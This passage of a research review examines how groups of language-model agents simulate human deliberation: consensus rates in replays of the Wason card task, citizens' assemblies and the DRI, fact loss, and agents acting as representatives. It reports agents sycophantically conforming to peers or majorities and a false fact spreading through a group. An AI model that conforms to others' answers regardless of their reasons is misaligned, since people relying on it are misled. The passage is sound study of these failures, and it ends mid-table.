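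The different starting points may explain much of this conflict. Many of Piao's agents started in the centre and could choose their contacts, while the agents in the two opposing communities were already divided. A model could easily move away from a neutral position, perhaps because it tends to write partisan reasons, and still give way to an opponent. The evidence on like-minded groups is also inconsistent. *Polarization of Autonomous Generative AI Agents Under Echo Chambers* (2024) found that agents in such groups could move to extreme positions, whereas Taubenfeld and colleagues found that their agents became more moderate.

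A simulated network can also divide without any change of opinion. In *Can We Fix Social Media?* (2025), Larooij and Törnberg let agents with personas post, repost and follow one another on a very simple platform. Agents formed echo chambers by following others like themselves, a few accounts received most of the attention, and politically extreme users had disproportionate influence. Agents can divide in this way, by whom they follow and hear, without contradicting anyone, so the result is weak evidence of whether they would oppose one another in a debate.

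### Convincing threads, different outcomes

Simulated conversations can look realistic even if agents agree too much. When participants in *The Collective Turing Test* had to pick the real Reddit thread from a pair, they chose the generated one 39% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Llama 3 70B's threads were more convincing than GPT-4o's. Participants identified the human thread in 56% of comparisons with Llama and 66% with GPT-4o.

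The test made the models' task easier in some ways. Each generated thread copied the human thread's pattern of replies and the approximate length of its comments, so the models didn't have to decide who would answer whom or when a dispute would end. The topics, such as food, leisure and sport, were not mainly political. About a fifth of the participants who were best at spotting the generated threads mentioned conformity, a category that included excessive agreement, while more of them mentioned style.

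The *DEBATE* simulations also used Llama 3.1 70B, a later version of the most convincing model. In full conversations, its stances differed from those of the people it represented by an average of 1.69 points on the six-point scale. The two studies used different topics and prompts, so their results are not directly comparable, but writing a convincing comment and matching a particular person's stance are clearly different tasks. A reader can judge whether a comment seems human-written without knowing what the person it represents believed.

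Readers also judge one thread at a time, while over-convergence is visible only across many groups. Suppose three in ten real councils reach full consensus on a library, but nine in ten simulated councils do. Every simulated transcript could pass for a real one, because real councils sometimes agree. A planner who read only the transcripts could not tell that six more in every ten simulated councils should have stayed divided.

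## Group problem solving: 100 human groups replayed with agents

The Wason card task is a logic puzzle that most people get wrong on their own. Four cards show A, S, 6 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to choose only the cards you need to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other.

Many people choose A and 6, which match the vowel and even number mentioned in the rule. The correct answer is A and 7, because an odd number behind the A or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Nothing behind the 6 could break it, since the rule allows an even number to have a consonant on the other side.

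*DeliData* (Karadzhov, Stafford and Vlachos, 2021) presents 500 online chats in which small groups worked on this task. Each person answered alone, discussed the puzzle for a few minutes and then answered again. A correct answer earned an extra dollar. Group members did not have to agree, and the instructions allowed them to resubmit their first answer. Correct answers rose from 11% before discussion to 33% after.

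In one chat about these four cards, three people started with three different wrong answers: 6 and S; A alone; and A, 6 and 7. The person who had chosen only A explained that even numbers don't need a vowel behind them, so there was no reason to turn over the 6. Another then switched to A and 7, the correct answer, and soon all three agreed on it. In a different chat, one person convinced two others that A alone was enough, and the group reached full consensus on that wrong answer.

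Karadzhov and colleagues labelled 2,048 of the 14,003 messages as agreement and only 111 as disagreement. But they labelled objections that came with a reason, such as the one about the 6, as "reasoning", so people objected more often than the disagreement count shows. A simulation could therefore match the low disagreement count but lack the objections that changed people's minds.

*The effect of diversity on group decision-making* (Karadzhov, Vlachos and Stafford, 2024) found in the same chats that groups that started with more varied answers improved more, whether or not anyone had started with the correct answer. This fits the pilot experiment, although the researchers did not control who was in each group in these chats.

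### One agent for each person

Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, replayed 100 of these groups with agents. Shao used the other 400 to tune the simulation and registered the tests before running them.

Each agent represented one participant. It received the four cards, the rule and that person's first answer, but not the correct answer, the other members' answers or the human chat. On its turn, it could write a short message stating its current selection, or pass. The discussion ended when the agents had agreed for two rounds, when they all passed, or after 25 messages. Each agent then gave a final answer, and Shao scored people and agents with the same code.

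The human starting answers mattered because current models solve this task far more often than people do. Without them, the agents could have improved the group's accuracy using knowledge the participants didn't have. In the main version, Shao also instructed each agent to defend its starting answer and repeated that answer in the prompt at every turn. All the agents ran on DeepSeek V4 Flash, either in chat mode or in a reasoning mode, where the model works through the problem before replying. Shao ran each group three times in each mode.

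### Counting people who never spoke

The human rate of full consensus depends heavily on how a researcher treats silent members. About a fifth of participants never posted a message. Shao calculated the rate four ways.

| Whose answers count | Human groups in full consensus | Number of groups |
|---|---|---|
| Every member's last recorded selection | 24.0% | 100 |
| Every member's, but only in groups where everyone posted | 51.1% | 45 |
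| Answers that people submitted after the chat | 52.0% | 98 |
| Only members who posted at least once | 57.0% | 100 |

Suppose three people settle on A and 7, while a fourth, who chose A and 6 when working alone, never posts. Under the first method, which compares the fourth person's old answer with the others' new ones, the group has no consensus. Under the last, which ignores the fourth person, it has full consensus. Either result could be misleading, because a silent person may disagree with the group, agree with it or have stopped paying attention.

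Agents could pass on every turn, but only 0.2% of them stayed silent throughout. Agent groups reached full consensus in 86.0% of runs in chat mode and 96.0% in reasoning mode, compared with 24.0% for human groups by the first method. Some of this gap comes from silent people whose old answers prevented a consensus.

The fairest comparison uses the 45 groups in which every person posted. Of these human groups, 51.1% reached full consensus, compared with 85.2% of their simulated counterparts in chat mode and 95.6% in reasoning mode. The differences are 34.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 19.3 to 48.9) and 44.4 points (29.6 to 59.3). The agents started from the same answers as the humans, so the human groups did not begin with more disagreement. Starting answers differed within 44 of the 45 groups.

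Shao chose this comparison after seeing the results, whereas the comparison of all 100 groups was in the registered plan. Using people's submitted answers gives nearly the same gaps, 34.0 and 43.9 points. This is reassuring, but it isn't independent confirmation, since at least 43 of the 45 groups are also among the 98. The 45 groups were also smaller than the rest, averaging 3.2 members instead of 4.4, so the gap might differ in larger groups. The procedures still differed too, because the program required a final answer from every agent, while people could leave an old answer in place.

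A planner who relied on these simulations would greatly underestimate how often groups stay divided. Some dissent remained in 48.9% of the 45 human groups, but in only 14.8% of the simulated groups in chat mode and 4.4% in reasoning mode. Running the simulation thousands more times would make the planner more confident in these low estimates without correcting them, because more runs reduce only random error.

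### What silence leaves out

Silent agents are rare partly because, in the usual design, an agent does no reasoning until its turn to speak. *Think-Before-Speak* (Yang and Lee, 2026) points out that people who say nothing at a town hall meeting may still be listening, changing their minds and judging whether it is safe to speak.

In Yang and Lee's design, each agent keeps a private record of how far others' remarks conflict with its position, how much support that position seems to have and whether speaking might isolate it. The agent updates this record as the discussion proceeds. Each agent then decides whether to speak, and the program gives the floor to the one with the shortest estimated response time. In simulated town halls about a climate policy, a stronger sense of conflict made agents more willing to speak, and pressure to stay silent made them less willing. Researchers would need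 to compare the agents with people at a real meeting to find out whether the right agents stay silent.

*Beyond What to Say* (2026), a paper about agents that play the party game Werewolf, similarly concludes from research on group chats that good language skills alone don't make a model stay silent at the right times, so developers have to design or train for it.

A simulation without silent members may also give agents too many chances to influence one another. In Shao's replay, nearly every agent stated its answer repeatedly, so the others could challenge it. A person who never posts avoids that pressure and may leave with the opinion they started with. This could explain some of the extra consensus in the full set of groups, but not the difference in the 45 groups where everybody spoke.

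### Three controls

Shao ran three more versions of the replay to test possible causes of the agreement. The table shows the percentages of all groups that reached full consensus on the correct answer and on a wrong one.

| Version | Mode | Agreed on correct answer | Agreed on wrong answer | Full consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main replay | Chat | 54.0 | 32.0 | 86.0 |
| | Reasoning | 84.0 | 12.0 | 96.0 |
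| No early stopping | Chat | 55.0 | 32.0 | 87.0 |
| | Reasoning | 88.3 | 11.7 | 100.0 |
| Reworded task | Chat | 36.7 | 43.3 | 80.0 |
| | Reasoning | 24.7 | 74.0 | 98.7 |
| No early stopping, peers' messages hidden | Chat | 26.3 | 4.7 | 31.0 |
| | Reasoning | 91.0 | 0.0 | 91.0 |

Full consensus was just as common when every discussion ran to the message limit. This rules out the possibility that early stopping inflated the result by ending discussions while everyone happened to agree, before some agents could change their minds again.

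Agreement remained very high when Shao reworded the famous puzzle, replacing its letters and numbers with "maple", "birch", "lantern" and "candle" but keeping the logic the same. The agents therefore didn't need the puzzle's familiar form to converge. But in reasoning mode they now agreed on a wrong answer in 74.0% of groups, so their near-unanimity was not a sign of accuracy.

The new words may have contributed to these errors, since they have meanings of their own and make the rule sound less natural. Shao didn't hide peers' messages in this version, so we can't tell whether the reasoning agents persuaded one another of the wrong answer or would each have chosen it alone.

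The last version is a control that hides the agents' messages from one another, like the sealed monologues in a simulated Korean poll on nuclear power. In chat mode, hiding the messages cut full consensus from 87.0% to 31.0%, so most of the agreement depended on the exchange. In reasoning mode, full consensus fell only from 100.0% to 91.0%, so most of those agents would have reached the same answer without a discussion.

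The exchange still affected which answer the reasoning agents chose. When they worked alone, they agreed only on the correct answer, but when they could see one another's messages, 11.7% of the groups settled on a wrong one. The control can't show what in the messages had this effect, because each message contained the sender's current selection as well as any argument for it. An agent could therefore follow the majority without weighing anyone's reasons.

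### Why sycophancy is not a full explanation

Shao warns against treating these results simply as group sycophancy. When reasoning agents changed their answers, 85.6% of the changes were towards the correct selection and 37.5% were towards the current majority. These figures overlap because the majority was sometimes right. Agents that only conformed would have followed the group whether it was right or wrong, and would have had nobody to follow when the messages were hidden.

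The reasoning agents seem to have replaced their assigned answers with the model's own, much as the simulated partisans drifted towards the model's default view. Only 17.1% kept their assigned answer. Agents that switch in this way fail to simulate the participants, even when they reach the right solution. Real participants' accuracy rose from 11% to 33%, while the reasoning agents' rose from 11% to 85%.

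Sycophancy is harder to rule out in chat mode. Seeing other agents' messages raised the share of groups that agreed on a wrong answer from 4.7% to 32.0%, as we would expect if agents gave in to one another. But it also raised the share that agreed on the correct answer from 26.3% to 55.0%, so some agents may have been persuaded by good arguments. Giving in and being persuaded could both have occurred in the same groups.

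Telling agents to defend their starting answers reduced agreement somewhat. Without this instruction, 98.7% of groups in chat mode and all groups in reasoning mode reached full consensus. The instruction lowered these rates to 81.7% and 96.0%, respectively. The main version also reminded agents of their starting answers at every turn, but this didn't reduce consensus further, and the chat rate was slightly higher at 86.0%. So the agents probably didn't abandon their positions just because they had forgotten them.

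The size of the effect also depends on the model. Shao replayed the same 100 groups with Qwen3-14B, a smaller open model, and 65.7% reached full consensus. That is 42 points above the human rate of 24.0%, but only about 14 points above the 52.0% rate based on submitted answers. Of the Qwen groups, 42.0% agreed on a wrong answer and 23.7% on the correct one.

A final rate of agreement can't distinguish a careful discussion from imitation. Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, therefore propose measuring how a group reaches its result. One of their measures, called balance, penalises groups whose opinions converge all at once or repeatedly converge and separate. If opinions converge steadily, its value is approximately

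1 − (largest narrowing in one round / total narrowing)

where narrowing means the fall in the standard deviation of opinions. A group whose standard deviation falls from 1.5 to 0.5 in a single round scores about 0, while one that takes four equal steps scores about 0.75. This could help to identify suspiciously quick agreement. In Shao's replay, 76.0% of the reasoning groups had shared an answer by the second round, compared with 26.7% of the chat groups. Speed alone doesn't prove that a discussion was poor, though, since a single sound explanation can settle a logic puzzle.

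### Replacing peers' arguments with unrelated ones

Adding other agents' messages to a prompt changes its length as well as its content, and either change could affect the answer. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) separated these effects using teams of ten copies of the same small model, without personas. The agents answered math problems from GSM-Hard and multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Hard, then revised their answers twice.

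In the debate condition, each agent saw the other nine agents' answers and reasoning before revising. In one control, it saw only its own previous answer. In another, it saw reasoning about unrelated problems, which made the prompt longer without offering relevant arguments. The table shows the average share of agents in a team that gave the team's most common answer. A team with eight matching answers out of ten scores 80%, even though it has not reached full consensus.

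| Test | Model | Peers' reasoning | Unrelated reasoning | No peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard | Qwen2.5 7B | 83.5% | 71.4% | 73.0% |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 67.6% | 40.1% | 46.5% |
| | Ministral 3 8B | 42.3% | 48.7% | 55.2% |
| MMLU-Hard | Qwen2.5 7B | 90.1% | 80.5% | 81.7% |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 79.6% | 62.1% | 64.0% |
| | Ministral 3 8B | 83.5% | 81.2% | 84.1% |

For Qwen and Llama, relevant messages clearly increased agreement but unrelated ones did not, so prompt length doesn't explain the increase. Ministral's agents, by contrast, agreed less on the mathematics problems when they saw their peers' work, and they abandoned 70.0% of their correct answers. Unrelated messages also reduced their agreement, so the additional text may have confused the model.

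The extra agreement didn't make the teams more accurate. In all six comparisons, the team's most common answer was correct less often after debate than after agents revised their work alone, although the differences for Llama were too small to be conclusive. Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute much of the agreement to sycophancy, because agents adopted the previous round's most common answer up to 85.5% of the time. But an agent may adopt that answer because the reasoning behind it is convincing. On the mathematics problems, Qwen's agents corrected 18.8% of their wrong answers after seeing their peers' work and abandoned only 6.9% of their correct ones.

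Bertalanič and Fortuna did not test human teams, so their results can't show whether the agents agreed more than people would. The results do support Shao's finding that exchanging messages can produce agreement. In a further test on the mathematics problems, agreement among copies of a larger Qwen model rose from 79.3% without peers to 96.5% with them, so the effect isn't confined to the smallest models.

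### Agreement before the facts are out

Early agreement is especially harmful when members hold different facts, as they did in the pilot experiment. In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) gave people and GPT-4.1 agents three tasks of this kind, including choosing an evacuation site.

| | Accuracy before discussion | Accuracy after discussion | Accuracy with all the facts from the start |
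|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 agents | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

The agents were more accurate than people when they had all the facts, but less accurate when they had to get them from one another. Discussion closed 54% of the gap between people's initial accuracy and their accuracy with all the facts, compared with 31% for the agents. Li and colleagues found that the agents settled on what everyone already knew and rarely asked what others might know.

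### A classroom discussion where agents agreed too little

Shao also replayed a discussion with no correct answer, and the error was in the opposite direction. Twenty students in Japan, in five groups, discussed the ethics of using AI in hiring. Eight of them had looked for a job before. The students rated five statements before reading about the subject, after reading, and after the discussion. The agents started from the ratings and other answers that students gave after reading.

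Shao measured the gap between the average opinions of the experienced and inexperienced students. Among the human students, the gap fell from 2.59 before the reading to 0.60 after the discussion. The simulated students ended about 1.91 apart, whether or not they were told to defend their opinions. During the discussion itself, they closed only about a quarter as much of the gap as the human students did.

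When the prompt repeated each agent's starting opinion at every turn, the agents came closer to the human result, reaching 64% of the total human reduction. This is puzzling because a reminder should make an agent hold on to its opinion, and in the card task the reminder made little difference. Shao ran each version only once, so the difference may be due to chance.

The result is a useful warning against assuming that simulated groups always agree too much, but with only 20 students it can't establish when they agree too little. The outcome measure was also different, since two sets of students can move closer on average without any group reaching full consensus. A locally run open model handled all the classroom text, so the model, as well as the topic, may have affected the result.

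Shao suggests that the agents moved less because they had no correct answer to converge on. This may be part of the explanation, but agents in the Ship of Theseus simulations converged strongly on a question that also had no correct answer. A better test would use the same model and measure of agreement for several kinds of question, with human groups discussing each one.

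## Citizens' assemblies: courteous discussion without opposing views

A citizens' assembly brings together ordinary people, usually chosen by lot, to study a public question, discuss it and recommend what to do. Organisers try to recruit members with different views so that there are differences to discuss. In *The Deliberative Deficit*, Flechtner (2026) compared groups of five agents with the members of 12 real assemblies on the same topics. The agents' discussions were about as respectful and well argued as people's, but the agents held similar views before the discussions began.

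The topics included replacing a bridge in Fremantle, Australia, healthcare in Switzerland, and begging in Uppsala, Sweden. Flechtner tested 11 configurations of models from five companies. The models are all now about a year old. Nine configurations used a single model for every agent, and two mixed models from different companies. Flechtner ran each configuration five times on each topic under each of three conditions, for a total of 1,980 runs.

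In a third of these runs, the agents only filled in a survey twice. In the other 1,320, they also held a discussion of ten messages over two rounds between the surveys. One prompt told them only that they were in a citizens' assembly and should deliberate. A longer one also asked them to be respectful, consider others' arguments and "not seek premature consensus". None of these agents had a persona.

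### Measuring shared reasoning

The survey came from political science, where *How Deliberation Happens* (Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues, 2023) used it to calculate the Deliberative Reason Index (DRI), which measures how well differences in people's preferences match differences in their reasons. Participants rate 20 to 40 statements about the issue, called considerations, and rank a few policy options. For example, an Australian citizens' jury on a road through the Daintree rainforest rated the statement that erosion from the road was permanently damaging coral reefs, and ranked options ranging from paving the road to closing it.

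For every pair of participants, the researchers calculate how similarly the two rated the considerations and how similarly they ranked the options. Both figures are Spearman correlations, which are 1 when two people put everything in the same order, −1 when their orders are exactly opposite and about 0 when they are unrelated. In the version Flechtner used, the index is

DRI = 1 − 2 × average of |agreement on considerations − agreement on preferences|

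where the average covers every pair in the group. A group scores 1 if each pair agrees on preferences exactly as much as on considerations. Random answers score around 0, and larger mismatches give negative scores.

Suppose Ruth and Omar, the two councillors, rate a list of considerations about the library and rank four options for it. The table shows their answers before a discussion and after each of two possible versions of it.

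| | Agreement on considerations | Agreement on preferences | DRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the discussion | 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| They discover why they disagree | −0.1 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| Omar copies Ruth's ranking | 0.4 | 1.0 | −0.2 |

At first they seem to share many reasons but want different things. In the first version of the discussion, they discover they disagree about how much debt the town can afford. Neither changes their ranking, but their reasons now explain their different preferences, so the DRI rises. In the second, Omar gives in on the ranking without changing his mind about anything else. They now fully agree on the ranking, but the DRI is as low as before.

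In the rainforest case, the DRI rose from −0.07 to 0.49. The jurors had agreed on many considerations from the start but not on what to do about the road. Niemeyer and colleagues attribute this mismatch to misleading claims by campaigners on both sides. The index rose in 16 of the 19 forums they studied. They argue that conformity should normally lower it, because people would copy one another's preferences without adopting the reasons, but they accept that it would rise if people conformed on both. Five identical agents would score a perfect 1 without any discussion, so a study of agents also needs to measure how much their views differ.

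### Similar views from the start

Flechtner measured this diversity by treating each participant's survey answers as a list of numbers and averaging the distance between every pair of lists. The distances have no natural unit, so only comparisons between groups are informative. The agents' diversity and DRI figures below come from runs with the longer prompt.

| Measure | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
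| Discussion quality, from 0 to 4 | 2.98 | 2.94 |
| Gain in DRI | 0.099 | 0.029 |
| Diversity before discussion | 18.8 | 6.5 |
| Diversity after discussion | 17.6 | 6.8 |

A program called AQuA scored the discussions on qualities such as how well speakers justified their views, respected one another and engaged with what others had said. The human score came from Europolis, a separate European deliberative poll on different topics, so it is only a general benchmark. Flechtner found that the agents acknowledged one another's points and built elaborate policies together, but rarely defended incompatible positions. When they seemed to differ, they were usually developing different parts of a shared position. This finding comes from reading the transcripts, not from counting disagreements, but it helps explain how discussions with so little opposition could score well on respect and engagement.

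The agents' gain in DRI was about 30% of the human gain, but that figure is very uncertain because the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from −0.004 to 0.076 for the agents and from 0.026 to 0.196 for the people. *Can LLMs deliberate?*, the source of the benchmark, reports that the agents' gain is statistically significant when all topics are pooled, but not after a correction for testing topics separately. The agents' largest gain, about 0.24, was on the Fremantle bridge. Their DRI fell on Swiss healthcare and begging in Uppsala.

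Human assemblies also typically give members balanced information and time to question it, often over several days, while the agents had ten messages and no briefing. Some of the human gain may therefore come from learning about the subject. If the agents began with very similar answers, their DRI may already have been high, leaving less room for improvement. Flechtner reports the gains but not the starting scores, so we can't tell how much this mattered.

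The difference in starting diversity is much clearer. In Shao's replay of the card task, the agents began with the same varied answers as the people and then agreed too often. In these assemblies, the agents started with about a third of the human diversity, and their views moved slightly further apart during the discussion, while people's moved closer together. Too much convergence during the discussion can't explain the lack of opposing views, because most of the disagreement was missing at the start.

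Part of this similarity was built into the design. The agents in a single-model group were copies of one model with the same instructions, and Flechtner set the temperature to zero, which makes a model choose its most likely next word instead of sampling from several. Five such copies should fill in a survey in much the same way. Zero temperature also makes repeated runs more alike, so the 1,980 runs provide less evidence than 1,980 independent runs would, and all of them cover the same 12 topics.

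The mixed-model groups are a better test, since their members could differ even at temperature zero. They began with a diversity of about 9.5, roughly half the human level. Using several companies' models therefore helped, but it produced much less diversity than recruiting people with different views. This is consistent with the opinion essays, in which five companies' models usually made the same main argument.

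Diversity rose slightly during discussion, by 0.26 with the longer prompt and 0.37 with the shorter one, from a starting value of about 6.5. This rise is harder to interpret because agents might drift apart this much just by filling in the survey a second time. The survey-only runs could rule this out, but Flechtner doesn't report the change in diversity for those runs.

### Giving agents the views of real members

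If identical instructions cause the similarity, different personas should remove it. Flechtner tested this in a pilot of 60 runs, with two models and three topics: the Fremantle bridge, Swiss healthcare and Australia's energy future. For each topic, a program sorted the real members into five clusters by how they had rated the considerations before their assembly. A model then wrote a short description of each cluster's outlook, without mentioning age, job or other demographics. Each description was rewritten until a second model could use it to work out reasonably well which considerations mattered most to that cluster. Each of the five agents in a group received a different outlook.

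This raised starting diversity from about 7.5 to 27.7, well above the human level. It overshot partly because every cluster got one agent, regardless of size. On energy, two clusters held 24 of the 29 members and another held only one, so that one person's outlook had as much weight in the simulation as an outlook shared by 14 people.

| Change during discussion | People | Agents with personas |
|---|---|---|
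| Agreement on considerations | +0.077 | +0.066 |
| Agreement on preferences | +0.104 | −0.008 |
| DRI | +0.099 | −0.058 |

People came to agree more on both considerations and preferences, especially preferences. The agents' agreement on considerations rose by nearly as much as people's. Their agreement on preferences did not rise, and neither that change nor the change in their DRI was distinguishable from zero. The human DRI figure covers all 12 assemblies, while the other human figures cover only the pilot's topics.

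Flechtner describes this as a reversal of the human pattern and suggests that agents adjust their considerations to fit their preferences. The second claim is doubtful because that adjustment should have raised the agents' DRI, which did not rise.

A simpler explanation for the fixed preferences is that each agent's prompt included an instruction to "adopt this viewpoint consistently" in both the discussion and the survey. Flechtner had clustered people only by their considerations, so that agents would work out their own policy preferences. But the model writing the personas had instructions to say which policies each outlook would support or oppose. One persona, for example, favoured strict preservation of the Fremantle bridge and opposed widening it. An agent with that persona would have to contradict its prompt to change its ranking much.

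The pilot is too small to establish what agents generally do, but it shows that personas can create plenty of disagreement at the start and that this disagreement can persist through a discussion. As in Shao's classroom replay, the simulated participants changed their minds less than people did. A planner who saw only the final rankings might wrongly conclude that the simulation had solved over-convergence.

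### Facts that disappear during discussion

A group can also lose the information that supports different views. *The Deliberative Illusion* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tracked facts through agents' discussions of 710 moral dilemmas from Reddit and 1,044 news stories. GPT-5 broke each dilemma and story into short facts, on average about 12 for a dilemma and 16 for a news story, and marked as critical those that could affect someone's judgment. Each agent received some of the facts and an assigned answer to a yes-or-no question. It wrote a post that was supposed to mention all its facts, then revised the post over three rounds after reading the others' posts.

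By the end, between 22% and just over 72% of the critical facts had disappeared from every agent's post, depending on the model, the type of story and who could read whose posts. Agents' answers also became more alike. In 59% to 76% of cases, depending on the model and setting, the final majority matched the answer the model gave when asked directly. This is fairly weak evidence that the groups returned to the model's own view, since guessing yes or no could match about half the time.

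In a control condition, GPT-4.1 agents revised their posts about news stories without seeing anyone else's, and the share of critical facts fell by 19.2 percentage points. It fell by 67.8 points when the agents could read one another's posts. Discussion therefore accounted for most of the loss, but more than a quarter of it would have happened through rewriting alone.

One dilemma concerned a woman whose boyfriend hadn't renewed his passport before a holiday they had both paid for. She asked whether it would be wrong to stop reminding him and travel alone. An agent assigned to say she was wrong began by mentioning that the couple had been together for over a year and that the passport had expired in May 2018. By its last post, it had dropped both facts and moved to a middle position. Leaving out the date is probably good summarising. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that some compression is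 useful but hard to tell from harmful loss. They had GPT-5 judge whether the facts remaining in any agent's post would seriously mislead a reader. It flagged 64.5% of the moral dilemmas and 58.4% of the news stories.

The agents' memory may explain some of the loss. After the first post, each agent saw its own previous post and other agents' posts, but not its original facts. The prompt included an instruction to keep known facts, but once a fact had dropped out of every post, no agent could recover it. A person who leaves something out of one comment can still bring it up later. Giving each agent its original facts in every round would be an easy way to test how much this matters.

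Human groups also drop facts, as the pilot-selection experiment found, and Wan and colleagues had no human discussions to compare with. The two studies' percentages aren't comparable, because the earlier study counted facts mentioned at any point, while Wan and colleagues counted facts still present in the latest posts. Their agents played social media users, who have less reason than assembly members to keep a full record of the evidence.

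Telling the agents to be stubborn kept their answers much further apart but made little difference to how many facts survived. Among people in the pilot-selection experiment, dissent seemed to keep discussion going and bring out more information. The agents, however, could keep disagreeing while their reasons lost detail. Neither a count of final votes nor an index like the DRI, which depends only on survey answers, would detect that loss.

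Groups mixing GPT, Gemini and Qwen models kept 59.8% of the critical facts in news stories, compared with 35.7% for groups of three GPT versions. Much of this improvement may come from including models that drop fewer facts, with mixing itself adding little. In the main experiment, Gemini and Qwen groups kept far more facts than GPT-4.1 groups, and the average of the three models' separate results was between 53% and 56%.

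### Agents as citizens' representatives

Some researchers want agents to take part in real decisions on people's behalf, mainly because people have little time. *Habermolt* (2026), which describes a public platform where agents deliberate for their users, points out that AI mediators still need people to be present, so human attention limits how many can take part. An agent that knows someone's views could join when that person can't. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) formalizes this role and reports that models can be fine-tuned to speak for absent individuals in a search for consensus. Veri, in *Testing LLMs as Discursive Agents in Deliberative Processes*, proposes a more limited use, in which agents based on real assembly members supply perspectives that a small group lacks.

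*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence for agents as representatives. In the experiment, 746 people helped divide a budget for AI safety. There were three ways to take part: joining a discussion with four agents, being interviewed by an agent that then spoke for them, or giving their views to a single AI that wrote the budget alone. Anthis, Burke and colleagues add that agents could discuss technical subjects that would take people a long time to learn, or policies that depend on information a company or government can't make public.

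People preferred having a representative to the single AI, but most preferred to take part themselves. Representatives closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction ratings between the single AI and direct participation, and 82% of the gap in fairness ratings. This is good evidence that people find the process acceptable, but a person can be satisfied with a representative that argues badly or concedes too early. People who took part directly also held their discussion with agents, so the study doesn't compare representatives with a human assembly.

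In an earlier stage of the same project, agents representing fictional people drafted rules for swarms of AI agents in 1,000 simulated discussions. Every discussion ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed. Anthis and colleagues attribute this partly to the task, since general policy statements easily satisfied the fictional people. They switched to a task in which the agents divided a fixed budget among four priorities, so more money for one meant less for another. This solution wouldn't always be available, because real assemblies often have to write recommendations in words.

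In 5,947 further simulations with budgets, representatives did move the result towards the preferences of the people they represented. But they had more influence if those people told them to write longer messages, be less cooperative or state exact figures. Agents also had more influence if they spoke later or ran on Claude Opus 5, and less if they ran on Mistral Large. Two citizens with equally good arguments could therefore have unequal influence because of a setting or a choice of model. Human discussions have unequal speakers too, but people can see who is dominating the discussion.

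False information is another risk. When Wan and colleagues gave one agent in a group a false version of a news story, 58.9% of the final group outputs contained the falsehood, even though the other agents had enough accurate facts between them to refute it.

Flechtner argues that agents should not act as independent participants in such decisions, because they don't reason across different perspectives the way citizens do. The low starting diversity is strong evidence against simulating an assembly with several copies of a model and a general instruction to deliberate. It is weaker evidence against using representatives that have interviewed real people, since those agents would start with different information. In the persona pilot, which is closer to that case, the problem was that preferences stayed fixed.

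Whether fixed preferences are a fault depends on the representative's job. Someone who sends an agent to bargain over a budget may want it to stick to their position. But an assembly is supposed to let people reconsider, and an agent that never reconsiders can only report what its user thought beforehand. Users may also learn less. In the experiment by Anthis and colleagues, people changed their policy views more when they took part themselves than when an agent spoke for them.

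Both sides of this dispute accept some uses of AI. Flechtner supports using it to summarise information, translate, moderate and suggest considerations to human participants, who would still do the reasoning. Anthis and colleagues recommend cautious experiments in which agents amplify human input without replacing it. They disagree mainly about whether an agent's contribution should count as an absent citizen's.

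To test this, people would need to complete the same survey before and after a real assembly, while agents briefed with their initial views discussed the same question separately. A good agent would have to match its user's opinions after the assembly as well as before it. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) describes such a comparison, using a South Korean deliberative poll on nuclear power.

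## A deliberative poll on nuclear power: opinions that move without an exchange

A simulated public can be wrong about what people think at the start, how discussion changes their minds, or both. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, researchers at KAIST and Seoul National University in South Korea tested six models on both. They compared personas with national surveys, ran debates with and without contact between the agents, and then tried to reproduce a real poll from 2017.

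The surveys used 640 Korean personas balanced by sex, age, education and region. Most of each persona's detail came from a short life story. GPT-6 Sol, the main model, played each persona and answered eight questions about the environment and the low birth rate. Each question offered two policies, such as stronger penalties for environmental harm and voluntary efforts by citizens and firms.

The personas' answers were far more uniform than real people's. For example, nearly all the personas preferred flexible working hours for parents to higher parental-leave pay, compared with 61% of real respondents. Across the eight questions, the share of personas choosing the first policy was off by an average of 31 percentage points. The other five models did little better, with average errors of 23 to 31 points.

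Personas with similar backgrounds also differed from each other less than similar real people do. Questions in the original environmental survey asked for a first and second choice from a longer list. On three of these questions, two personas of the same sex, age group, education and region chose the same pair of options 46% to 47% of the time, compared with 4% to 8% for real respondents matched in the same way. The model answered at temperature zero, which may have made the answers more alike, but sampling at a higher temperature did not bring the average answers on the two-policy questions any closer to the population's.

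The personas were no better at reproducing differences between groups. When the survey showed one group favouring a policy more than another, the personas matched the direction in 49 of 110 comparisons, reversed it in 51, and tied in ten. The life stories didn't help either, since personas with only four demographic facts had an average error of 30 points. A planner could therefore recruit a perfectly balanced set of personas and still start with the wrong opinions.

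### Debates and sealed monologues

The researchers next put the agents in rooms of six, with three on each side according to their survey answers. The debates followed the format of Taubenfeld and colleagues, with three rounds and each agent choosing privately between the two policies after each round. The prompt did not remind agents which side they had chosen.

In the sealed monologue, the same agents went through the same steps, but each saw only its own earlier turns. The table shows GPT-6 Sol's results for the seven questions on which it had enough personas on both sides. The first three columns of figures give the percentage choosing the first policy, and the last two give the average number of agents, out of six, who supported it at the end.

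| First policy, and the alternative | People | Personas | "You are a South Korean citizen" | After debate | After monologue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment before economic growth | 68 | 90 | 100 | 5.70 | 5.70 |
| Penalties before voluntary efforts | 54 | 43 | 16 | 2.50 | 1.95 |
| Climate adaptation before renewable energy | 70 | 97 | 19 | 5.95 | 6.00 |
| Renewable technology before recycling | 51 | 12 | 100 | 1.50 | 1.45 |
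| Childcare services before better teaching | 58 | 79 | 98 | 5.55 | 5.80 |
| Tax benefits before cash support | 56 | 11 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
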